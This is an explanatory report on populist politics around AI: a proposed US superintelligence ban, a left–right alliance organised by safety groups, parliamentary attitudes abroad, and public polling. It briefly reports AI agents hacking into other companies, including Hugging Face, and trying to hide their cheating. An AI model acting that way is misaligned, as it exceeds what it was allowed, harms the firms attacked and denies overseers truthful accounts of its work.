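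The bill would also require the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American pause would take effect even without one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to this.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill and the proposed moratorium will expire in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them.

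### Would the ban cover today's AI?

The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include the ability to deceive people, modify the system's own functions, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and get around restrictions in order to hack into computers. In November 2026, Del Schlangen objected in the libertarian magazine Reason that existing AI already has some of these traits.

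The wording supports Schlangen. One trait is enough to make a system illegal, and the first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. A system that automates research qualifies however "greatly" is interpreted. Sanders and Casar stated in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Axios's report that the OpenAI agents in the July incident had tried to hide their cheating also supports Schlangen.

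A court might narrow the ban by counting a listed ability only in a form that could lead to superintelligence, but "could lead to" is so loose that it would probably exclude very little. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. That is true of the pause, which has a computing threshold, but the ban on precursors, as Schlangen describes it, applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a system with a listed trait. That could include someone who merely downloaded one. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer who ignored signs of a banned ability could go to prison without having meant to create it.

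Neither sponsor appears to have answered Schlangen directly. Their early summary says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as unauthorised hacking, so they may want the ban to cover some existing models. If so, the ban's breadth is partly deliberate, although companies would need time to remove the abilities before anyone faced prosecution.

Schlangen also complains that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The sponsors' comparison with nuclear weapons offers an answer, since governments don't wait for an illegal bomb to explode before acting. The comparison fits a system that can help design a bioweapon better than one that speeds up AI research, because the ability to speed up research could also help researchers make AI safer.

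Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks Republicans might support it in the next Congress. This narrower bill would omit deception and hacking, but it would still have to define how much help from AI is too much. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. A strict limit would therefore restrict work already under way.

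### Other plans on the left

Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, was just as harsh about the owners when he shared the stage with Sanders at Stanford. He described a "new gilded age" of technology billionaires who think they would have been "heroic conquerors" in another era, and said they had told him so. But he opposes the moratorium and wants to "steer" AI. He would let data centres expand, with an emphasis on renewable energy and efficient water use.

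Khanna also set out seven principles for "Democratic AI". Companies would use AI to help people do their jobs better, and workers would get a fair share of the profits when it made a company more productive. Khanna wants hiring people to stay easier than hiring digital agents. These ideas suit voters who fear for their jobs but don't want to give up AI. They offer little protection against losing control of an AI system. In September, Khanna separately called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

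Casar has also tried to restrict everyday uses of AI. His Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act, from July 2025, would ban companies from using automated systems and people's personal data to set individual prices and wages. It would stop a delivery company, for instance, from offering one driver less than another for the same trip because its software predicted that he would accept it. This problem exists whether or not forecasts about superintelligence are right, and a ban on superintelligence would not address it.

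Some writers on the left think the alarm about catastrophe is a mistake. Whitney Curry Wimbish and David Dayen of the progressive magazine *The American Prospect* made this case in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* in September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade" went viral. They argue that mass panic is the worst setting for making sound policy. They also suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown for financial reasons, because they are spending their investors' money very quickly.

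That weekend, Altman put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public, citing safety, and Amodei called on the industry to slow down and suggested letting the biggest companies coordinate. Wimbish and Dayen see the beginnings of a cartel in these moves. They took Amodei's statement that the government and the public "need to have a stake" in AI as a request for taxpayers' money.

The timing is consistent with their theory, but also with a sincere reaction to the hacking incidents, and a company can profit from a true warning. Their suspicion is a stronger argument against a slowdown run by the companies than against the bill from Sanders and Casar, which would have a federal department set the terms. Still, Sanders relies heavily on executives' statements that they are losing control. If those statements were partly marketing, he would have to rely more on the incidents to make his case.

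Wimbish and Dayen would rather use existing laws. Those laws can deal with some of the harm, since Sanders and Casar themselves say that the companies' AI broke the law when it hacked into other firms. But a prosecution for hacking starts after the break-in, and Sanders and Casar want the government to decide whether a system is safe before a company releases it.

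## What do the two sides agree on, and who organises their alliance?

Sanders and Bannon shared a stage on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a meeting in Washington about keeping AI under human control. Both attacked the industry's "oligarchs" and asked for tougher rules, but they disagreed about who should make the rules and how to treat China. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, brought them together.

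### The Pro-Human Assembly

Two days earlier, Trump had dismissed the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, and he blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that the companies should police safety themselves and that a moratorium would let China get ahead.

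Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, at their summit the following week. The treaty would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*. Sanders called regulation "as American as apple pie" and said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. He complained that the public had almost no say in the AI revolution (Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una "Asamblea Pro-Humanos"* (2026)). He also told AI executives to stop funding super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited money, against candidates who want limits on AI.

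Bannon spoke next. He wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home, so that China could not buy American chips legally or on the black market. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". He thought Congress would take too long to pass a law, so the president would have to act.

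The day before, Bannon had told Axios that the oligarchs had "lied from the beginning" about the dangers of unrestrained development. This is wrong about some of them. Altman, Amodei and Musk often warned early in the AI boom that the technology could be dangerous, as Mickle notes in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, and Altman told Congress in 2023 that it could "go quite wrong". Bannon could more accurately have accused them of building it despite their own warnings.

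The other speakers included two Republicans in Congress, Senator Marsha Blackburn and Representative Chip Roy, and two Democrats, Blumenthal and Casar. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, also spoke. The programme listed a Catholic archbishop, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot.

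Some on the left thought the alliance was too broad. World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and the unions of legitimising the "fascist right" by appearing with Bannon and with Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. It also reports that the assembly called a national walkout for 20 October and launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations that would focus on the state legislative sessions in January.

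### A declaration that both sides could sign

The Future of Life Institute had given the alliance a common text six months earlier. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and company accountability. Its main demands are:

- **Superintelligence:** Nobody should develop it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support.
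- **Control:** Powerful systems must have an off-switch, and nobody should design them to copy or improve themselves without human direction. Outside reviewers should be able to prohibit highly autonomous systems before developers build them.
- **Power:** There should be no AI monopolies and no bailouts, and the public should share in the gains.
- **Children and users:** Companies should test chatbots before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts, and should not foster emotional dependence in children.
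- **Liability:** Developers should be legally responsible for defects. Executives should face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm.

More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed the text. The signatories include Bannon, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, has also signed, so the text has at least one supporter from the technology elite.

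The declaration is less populist than many of its supporters. It accuses companies of concentrating power in "unaccountable institutions", but it does not describe a virtuous people with a single will. Its condition for superintelligence gives a say to scientists as well as the public.

Such a broad group could agree partly because the text leaves out the hardest subjects, including China and which public body should provide oversight. It says that major decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support rather than "unilateral corporate or government decree", which is hard to reconcile with Bannon's preference for presidential orders.

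Some unions also found the principles too weak on work. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute supported their "spirit" but published its own statement alongside them that asked for stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in how employers introduce AI.

### Which agreements could become law?

| | Populist right | Populist left |
|---|---|---|
| **Enemy named** | "Broligarchs" and transhumanists | Billionaire "oligarchs" |
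| **Harm stressed** | Lost jobs, danger to children, an affront to human nature | Lost jobs, concentrated wealth, loss of control of AI |
| **Remedy** | Mandatory tests; for Bannon, government approval too | A ban on superintelligence, approval of other advanced AI, public ownership |
| **Who should hold authority** | The president (Bannon); Congress, courts and states (Hawley) | Congress and a new federal department |
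| **China** | Cut it off from American technology (Bannon) | Sign a treaty with it |

Mandatory testing of powerful models is the point of agreement closest to becoming law. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require it, and the Humans First letter and Sanders and Casar's bill both propose adding government approval. The dispute over who should hold authority may matter less here than it seems, because Congress could pass a law that the president's officials enforce, and Bannon could still ask the president for an order in the meantime.

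Protecting children is nearly as promising, but the details divide people. Humans First supports Florida's proposed AI Bill of Rights, which would require children to get a parent's permission before opening an account with a chatbot companion. Enforcing it would probably require age checks, and critics fear that adults would also have to hand over identity documents. At a Humans First meeting in Manhattan in March, almost everyone raised a hand when asked if mass surveillance worried them, according to Spitfire News. Its reporter also pointed out that Republican officials would be enforcing many of the laws that left-wing members were being asked to support.

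The two sides could agree on protecting household electricity bills from the effects of data centres and on letting communities refuse a project. Sanders's moratorium bill would require both. Humans First, in one version of its protest website, rejects a national moratorium but defends each community's right to decide. Both sides might therefore support a law that let communities veto projects, but a national moratorium would divide them.

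People on both sides support a ban on superintelligence in principle. In October 2025, Bannon signed a statement calling for one, as Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reported. That ban, like the one in the declaration, would last only until scientists found a safe way to build superintelligence and the public wanted it. The Sanders and Casar bill would make the ban permanent and create a new federal department, which may be hard to sell to conservatives who want fewer agencies.

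Sanders and Bannon could both support keeping AI chips from China now, since Sanders's data centre bill would also stop exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. They differ over what should happen next. Sanders's restriction would end if China adopted similar rules, and he wants to negotiate with its government. Bannon wants a complete quarantine and set no such condition for ending it. A quarantine would make China less likely to cooperate on a treaty. Bannon also put it before domestic regulation, so his supporters could be left waiting for American rules until someone decided that China was sufficiently cut off.

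Both sides are hostile to technology oligarchs, but they mostly don't share a policy. Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies, whereas Bannon complains about the owners' influence on Trump and the companies' use of foreign workers. Both sides object to the industry's election spending, but even there they have not agreed on a law. Casar would abolish super PACs, according to Straight Arrow News. Humans First asks politicians to pledge to refuse money from 11 companies and their biggest investors.

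### Who built the alliance?

The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark leads, did much of the organising before Sanders and Bannon appeared together. It gathered about 90 political, religious and union leaders at a hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. The guests did not know who else was coming until they entered the room, according to a story excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026).

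The institute, an AI safety organisation, wrote the declaration's preamble, according to its own website for that meeting, *Keep The Future Human* (2026). The preamble's opening paragraph, which is the same on the website as in the published version, combines the two sides' grievances. It warns that machines will replace people "in most jobs", which is Sanders's main complaint, and that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity, which is Hawley's.

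The Future of Life Institute also has working relationships on both sides. Tegmark joined a panel that Sanders held in April with American and Chinese scientists, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). On the right, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from harmful AI companions, according to the institute.

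#### Why safety groups wanted these allies

The institute's representatives say they chose their allies in response to the companies' power. Emilia Javorsky said the organisers had deliberately left out industry leaders such as Altman and Musk and instead invited unions, religious groups and other civil society organisations (Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*). This was a change from 2023, when Musk was among more than 30,000 people who signed the institute's open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months. He later founded his own AI company.

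Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, was pleased to find an issue on which Bannon and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a wider change of strategy. Donors had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk of human extinction seriously. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked this risk lowest among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships. Populist politicians already had audiences for those worries. The alliance gives safety groups a way to reach these audiences, although many of the new allies do not share the groups' fear of extinction.

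#### Where Humans First came from

Humans First has a similar origin. Mickle reports that it was "spun out of" the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. When Spitfire News asked about funding, an organiser said the center had incubated the group. According to the group's website, it has since become independent. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile account from the right, says two of the center's employees incorporated the group in California.

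The group chose different organisers for different audiences. Kremer began as its director of conservative coalitions and later became its chair, while Alexander McCoy directed its work on the left. At the Manhattan meeting, three organisers with left-wing backgrounds spoke to a largely liberal audience, while Joe Allen, the former *War Room* correspondent who helped start the group, sat at the back. McCoy said that opposing the industry had given him "weird bedfellows". The group calls itself nonpartisan, but by June it was telling reporters that its main aim was to rally conservatives, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Kremer suits that task because nobody on the right can easily question her loyalty to Trump, as Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* explains.

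#### Who paid?

Some of the alliance's money came from technology fortunes. In *Finances*, the Future of Life Institute says that Musk paid for its first research grants soon after its founding in 2014. It also reports a major gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and part of that gift serves as an endowment. The institute has received more than 1,800 donations in all and says it takes no money from Big Tech.

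Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that it sold for about $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. He had expected the gift to raise $25 million at most. He has since distanced himself from the institute, objecting that it moved from a broad programme on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy. Given that objection, he is probably not directing the alliance through his donation. In March 2026 the institute launched a national campaign for AI regulation with a budget of several million dollars.

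Less is known about who funds Humans First. The Dossier reports that the Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. That money went to the center, and the organiser did not make clear to Spitfire News who has paid for Humans First since it became independent. Opponents cite these connections when they accuse the movement of astroturfing, or making a funded campaign look spontaneous.

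Even The Dossier concedes that the organisers did not create Bannon's views on AI. They did not create every local campaign either. Bart and Amy Snyder, Republican farmers in Indiana, began fighting a data centre after learning that a company planned to build it 300 yards from their home. Other newcomers soon met the established groups. For example, a musician and a teacher in Boise, Idaho, started a local branch of PauseAI, which aims to halt AI development. PauseAI gets some of its money from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI.

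## Do populists outside the United States also oppose AI?

Left-wing populists outside the United States often oppose AI, but on the right, Hawley and Bannon seem to have few allies in other countries' parliaments. The widest evidence comes from *Meeting the Coming Wave*, in which Chueri and Törnberg (2026), two researchers in Amsterdam, examined 1,514,950 speeches that politicians gave in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include Germany, Britain, Argentina, India, Japan and Kenya, as well as the United States. The researchers studied how politicians expect AI to affect work and what they want governments to do about it.

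### How a language model read the speeches

A search for words connected with AI and automation in each language narrowed the set to 19,411 speeches. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then identified 5,317 that linked AI to work. Of these, 3,076 did so directly, for example by discussing jobs or wages, and the rest did so more loosely, through subjects such as productivity.

The model recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity, or both. It also sorted the speakers' proposals into four groups:

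- **Enablement and investment:** helping firms and public services to adopt AI, or paying for infrastructure.
- **Regulation and restriction:** safeguards, bans, robot taxes, or a say for workers in how employers use AI.
- **Training:** teaching people new skills.
- **Compensation:** supporting people who lose out, through unemployment insurance, a basic income or shorter working hours.

Chueri and Törnberg did not give the model the speakers' parties or the study's expected results. This made it harder for the model to rely on stereotypes about parties, though some speakers probably revealed their party in what they said.

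When people checked the results for 538 speeches, the model and the lead coder agreed 97.8 percent of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. The model was somewhat less accurate at labelling threats, opportunities and proposals, scoring 0.89 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 means no missed or wrongly added labels. A second person coded 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, and agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 percent. Errors of this size could obscure a small difference between parties but are unlikely to explain the large one that Chueri and Törnberg found.

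### The radical left objects and the radical right doesn't

The table shows how often speeches by each type of party described AI as a threat or an opportunity, counting only speeches that took a clear position. The figures are estimates adjusted for country, party and year. They can add up to more than 100 percent because a speech can describe AI as both.

| Type of party | AI as a threat to work | AI as an opportunity | Main response |
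|---|---|---|---|
| **Radical left** | About 90% | Less than a third | Regulation and restriction |
| **Green** | More often than as an opportunity | Less often than as a threat | Split between regulation and enablement |
| **Social democratic** | About as often as an opportunity | About as often as a threat | Enablement and investment |
| **Liberal, conservative and Christian democratic** | About a third | Roughly 80–86% | Enablement and investment |
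| **Radical right** | About a third | Roughly 80–86% | Enablement and investment |

The radical right was only slightly more likely than the mainstream right to call AI a threat. On the radical left, Chueri and Törnberg cite Germany's Die Linke among the parties that want public limits on how employers use AI. Die Linke had earlier asked for a national body to vet AI in high-risk industries before full rollout, as CoinGeek reported when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal.

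Support for AI was the norm across all the parliaments. Enablement and investment made up 55.2 percent of the proposals, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, and training 20.6 percent. Compensation made up only 2.3 percent, although earlier research on automation had led researchers in Chueri and Törnberg's field to expect much more. The proposals for regulation often had aims other than keeping workers in their jobs, and the largest group of them, 36.1 percent, concerned copyright, the media and creative work.

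Even in 2026, well under 1 percent of parliamentary speeches discussed AI and work, and no type of party raised the subject much more than the others.

#### Why the radical right welcomes AI

The result is surprising because several earlier studies found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to support the radical right. A party with those voters would seem to have good reason to attack AI. Chueri and Törnberg argue that parties fit a new subject into arguments they already make. Radical-right parties talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries, so they can easily support AI. They have less to say about workplace rules and the rights of organised labour.

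The speeches fit this explanation but don't rule out others. Perhaps too few people have lost jobs to AI for a party to gain much by complaining about it. Chueri and Törnberg accept that visible job losses could still produce a nationalist and populist campaign against the technology. Hawley has already shown how one might sound by treating the technologists' ambitions as a betrayal of America. Nationalism can therefore lead populists to support AI or to oppose it.

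Being in power also seems to affect how parties talk about AI. Governing parties were more likely to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment, while opposition parties spoke more of threats and regulation. The difference remained when Chueri and Törnberg compared parties of the same type in the same country and year, but it was smaller than the gap between the radical left and the right. A government has to answer for economic growth and public services, which gives it a reason to sound confident about AI. The comparison can't show that taking office changes a party's views.

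#### What the study misses

The study covers AI's effects on work, so it would leave out a politician who warned only that people might lose control of AI. Chueri and Törnberg also stopped collecting speeches in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face.

The data come mainly from lower houses of parliament, so the American data leave out Hawley and Sanders, who are senators, and Bannon, who holds no office. That may partly explain why the United States appears among the countries most optimistic about AI. The data for other countries could have similar gaps, because a movement can be prominent on podcasts and in street protests long before it wins seats. Turkey and Hungary, where populists have governed for many years, are not among the 33 countries.

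The study also sorts parties by ideology rather than populism. Many radical parties are populist, but a speech by one of their members may not set the people against an elite. Nobody has yet scored these speeches for populism the way Hawkins's graders score presidents.

### Britain's Greens and the "tech billionaires"

Zack Polanski, who leads the Green Party of England and Wales, talks about AI much as Sanders does. Sheera (2026) reports in *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on ‘Energy Guzzling’ Data Centres* that in August he accused the Labour government of putting "AI tech billionaires" ahead of communities short of water and called for a pause on new data centres. "Data should serve people, not the other way around," he said in a statement quoted in w.media's *The Green party calls for tighter rules on UK data centers*.

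Polanski also said that data centres were getting priority for water and electricity because the government had classed them as critical infrastructure. The government denies that data centres would automatically come first in a water shortage, according to Barber, a reporter for the left-wing site Left Foot Forward. The government called a pause "a disaster for jobs and national security". A pause has some support outside Polanski's party. UK Parliament (2026) lists 20 signatures on a motion for a national moratorium, including those of the Labour MP Richard Burgon and the Green MP Adrian Ramsay.

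Polanski's remarks on AI are only partly populist by Mudde's definition, although Cycling UK's *Green Party autumn conference 2025* has the subtitle "The left can do populism too". He sets ordinary people against billionaires, but he mainly accuses the government of having the wrong priorities, which is a milder charge than corruption.

In September the Greens turned to the danger from AI itself. *Green Party plan to curb tech giants* (Brown, 2026) describes a five-point plan that includes a global AI regulator and a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The party published the plan early, after a safety researcher at Anthropic put the risk of AI threatening the human species within ten years at more than 10 percent. Radio Royal's *Greens propose AI crackdown in new policy push after existential warnings* also lists protections for workers, public money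 for AI "for the public good" and British infrastructure to replace American technology. Chueri and Törnberg found the same mixture of restriction and investment among green parties generally. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science and Technology Committee, agreed that AI needed regulation but called the announcement "a hodge-podge of buzzwords".

Non-populist politicians have gone further on catastrophic risk. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from a group close to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). By December, Burnham himself was warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it (PoliticsHome, *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?*,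 2026). A study of speeches about work would miss most of this debate.

### Argentina's offer to AI companies

Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, attacks his country's establishment as "the caste" and wants to shrink the state. He has promised to keep AI "unregulated". *Milei promises tech firms new laws and 'unregulated' AI in Argentina* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) quotes a June *Financial Times* article by Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger. They offered AI companies "the most attractive legal and fiscal environment" and hoped that Buenos Aires would do for AI what Amsterdam did for seaborne trade in the 17th century.

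They also proposed "non-human corporations", companies run by AI agents or robots. Owners would have limited liability, so they could lose only what they had invested. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the threat of prison, which deters human executives, would not deter an AI. As Lopez (2026) points out in *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms*, the draft law is more cautious than the article because it still requires a human in charge. According to Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, Sturzenegger defended the draft law before a Senate committee on 24 June, saying there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe.

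Milei's populism is compatible with his enthusiasm for AI companies. His enemy is the political class, so he can present regulation as another way for it to hold everyone else back. As Mudde would expect of a thin-centred ideology, Milei's populism takes its programme from libertarianism. Chueri and Törnberg's explanation fits him less well. He talks about national success but hopes to achieve it by inviting in foreign companies, which has little to do with technological sovereignty.

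In Argentina, one of Milei's opponents attacks the technology elite. Elisa Carrió, who leads a party that campaigns against corruption, accused Milei of promoting the "private totalitarianism" of a single corporation, Peter Thiel's. Thiel had met Milei in Buenos Aires in April and reportedly bought a house there. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* (2026) describes these events, along with Milei's meetings with Altman and Zuckerberg and his gift of a chainsaw to Musk.

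The offer has so far brought more announcements than construction. In October 2025, two weeks before midterm elections, Milei's office celebrated a $25 billion data centre project involving OpenAI. The company had signed only a letter of intent and didn't plan to spend any of its own money (Buenos Aires Times, *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash*, 2025). More than six months later, nobody had presented the project to the government (Buenos Aires Times, *Chau GPT?*, 2026). Milei was still advertising Argentina as a refuge without rules at the end of September (Politi, *Javier Milei promociona a Argentina como un refugio sin reglas*, 2026).

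### Do populists and technology companies share an enemy?

The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato thinks that populists and large technology companies have a good deal in common, so Milei may be less of an exception among populists than he seems. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), Fortunato notes that a few companies control the chips, data and leading models that advanced AI needs. As hospitals, banks and governments come to depend on those models, the companies' decisions about design, access and price begin to work like public rules. Regulators, independent courts and international bodies could restrain the companies, but populist leaders describe these institutions as obstacles to decisive action, and the companies see them as barriers to growth and to the use of data. Fortunato concludes that both groups are weakening democratic oversight, even though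 they have different motives and needn't be coordinating.

Milei and Trump's order against state AI laws both fit this argument well. But Fortunato names no populist leader or party, and his American examples are general, such as weaker regulatory agencies and less antitrust enforcement. The parliamentary evidence also fits his argument poorly. If populism made politicians friendlier to technology companies, radical-right parties should be keener on AI than conservatives and liberals are, but Chueri and Törnberg found them about equally keen. Ordinary right-wing support for business alone could explain the speeches.

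The argument fails for most of the left. Sanders and Casar want a new federal department with power over AI companies, and Die Linke wanted a supervisory body. Polanski's party would even support a world regulator, the kind of international institution that Fortunato expects populists to resist. The Humans First letter is a counterexample on the right, since its signers asked for mandatory government approval of powerful models.

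Bannon is harder to classify because he wants strict rules for AI companies but has long been hostile to federal agencies and would rather rely on the president. He shares the dislike of independent institutions that Fortunato describes, but not the companies' goals. The companies might come to need those institutions, since an independent court could protect a company that a president had singled out.

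Fortunato's argument is therefore more convincing when applied to populists who are anti-pluralist in Müller's sense than to everyone who attacks billionaires. A leader who claims to be the people's only representative has a reason to resent any court or regulator that can overrule him, whether or not he likes AI. But an elected government that decides against regulating AI isn't necessarily hostile to democratic oversight. Milei, for example, has put his plan for AI-run companies before Argentina's Congress, which can reject it.

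## Does the public share the populists' distrust and their aims?

Most Americans share the populists' distrust of the people who run AI companies, and large majorities want stricter rules. They agree much less about who should make the rules, and their support for regulation doesn't always extend to bans. Many also tell pollsters they know too little about AI to answer.

### Distrust of the people in charge

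In March 2026, pollsters asked 1,397 American adults whether the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Only 5 percent said yes, 47 percent said no, and 46 percent said they didn't know enough to say, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among Democrats and independents, 54 percent said no, compared with 35 percent of Republicans. But only 5 percent of Republicans said yes, and 56 percent said they didn't know enough.

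In the poll, people who said they knew more about AI were more distrustful, which is evidence against ignorance as the cause. Of those who said they knew a great deal, 64 percent felt unrepresented, compared with 29 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. However, people rated their own knowledge. The oldest respondents rated theirs lowest and were also the least likely to feel unrepresented, so age may explain part of the difference.

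Pollsters who use harsher wording can find apparently populist majorities. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) cites a battleground poll by Navigator Research, a progressive group, in which 65 percent of voters agreed with a statement that AI executives are "part of a corrupt elite", profit from harmful, addictive products and use the money to manipulate politics. Respondents who believed only one of these charges had to accept or reject them all. The statement also left out the virtuous people and their general will, two parts of Mudde's definition of populism, so the result doesn't show that 65 percent of voters are populists.

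Groups with a stake in the issue paid for some of the other polls. The Little Tech Association, which has about 200 technology companies as members, commissioned a July 2026 survey in which seven in ten Americans said that Big Tech companies and their chief executives had too much power (Axios, *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*, 2026). In a January poll for the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, 49 percent of registered voters thought Trump was following a pro-Big Tech agenda on AI (Axios, *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties*, 2026).

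Young adults distrust technology executives even when pollsters ask about them by name. CNBC and Generation Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reported that at least 65 percent distrusted each leader. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35 percent.

Some of this distrust probably has little to do with AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,265 people about the economy in December 2025 and reported that a vast majority chose a statement that things in America are "rigged for the elite" and that big corporations and the wealthy in general are to blame. This supports Merchant's view that the grievance is mainly with the economy.

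### Trust in government and in experts

In 2019, 58 percent of voters were more concerned about government than about technology companies, while 35 percent were more concerned about the companies. Slightly more voters now see Big Tech as the bigger threat, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. Republicans are split, and very conservative voters still see government as the bigger threat by 11 points. Bannon's demand for government approval of AI systems may therefore be hard to sell to some of the voters politically closest to him.

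People also doubt that the government can provide the regulation they want. In a Fox News poll from early 2026, 63 percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly (Bevan 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*). The share who were confident had barely changed since 2023, falling from 39 percent to 36 percent (RealClearPolling 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*).

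Neither party has won much trust on AI. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better, according to an Associated Press report on the same poll (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Republicans had a small lead in a *New York Times*/Siena poll earlier that month (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026), and Democrats had one in an October poll (Navigator Research, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*, 2026).

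The public shows less sign of hostility to experts. In a 2025 Gallup survey that Public Citizen cites, 72 percent of Americans said independent experts should test AI products for safety. Many people who distrust the owners would apparently let experts check their products. But the question doesn't measure trust in scientists generally, and people can judge experts more harshly when asked about them in the abstract, as Americans did in the older survey that Mede and colleagues cite.

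### How many people want stricter rules?

In the March Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent in April 2025. Straight Arrow News cites the figure as a sign that voters share the concerns of Casar and Bannon. The pollsters asked only whether the government was doing enough "or not", so people who thought it was doing too much had no separate option.

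The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults, conducted in June and July 2026, that offered that option. Only 8 percent chose it, while 68 percent said the government had done too little and 22 percent said about the right amount. The majority for more regulation therefore doesn't depend on Quinnipiac's wording.

Most people also favour safety when a question mentions a trade-off. In the Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted in September, 76 percent put safety ahead of innovation and 12 percent put innovation first. A Fox News poll found that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to keep ahead of countries like China, which is the goal Trump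 mainly cites when he argues against strict rules.

| Answer | Survey | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 74% | 88% | 59% |
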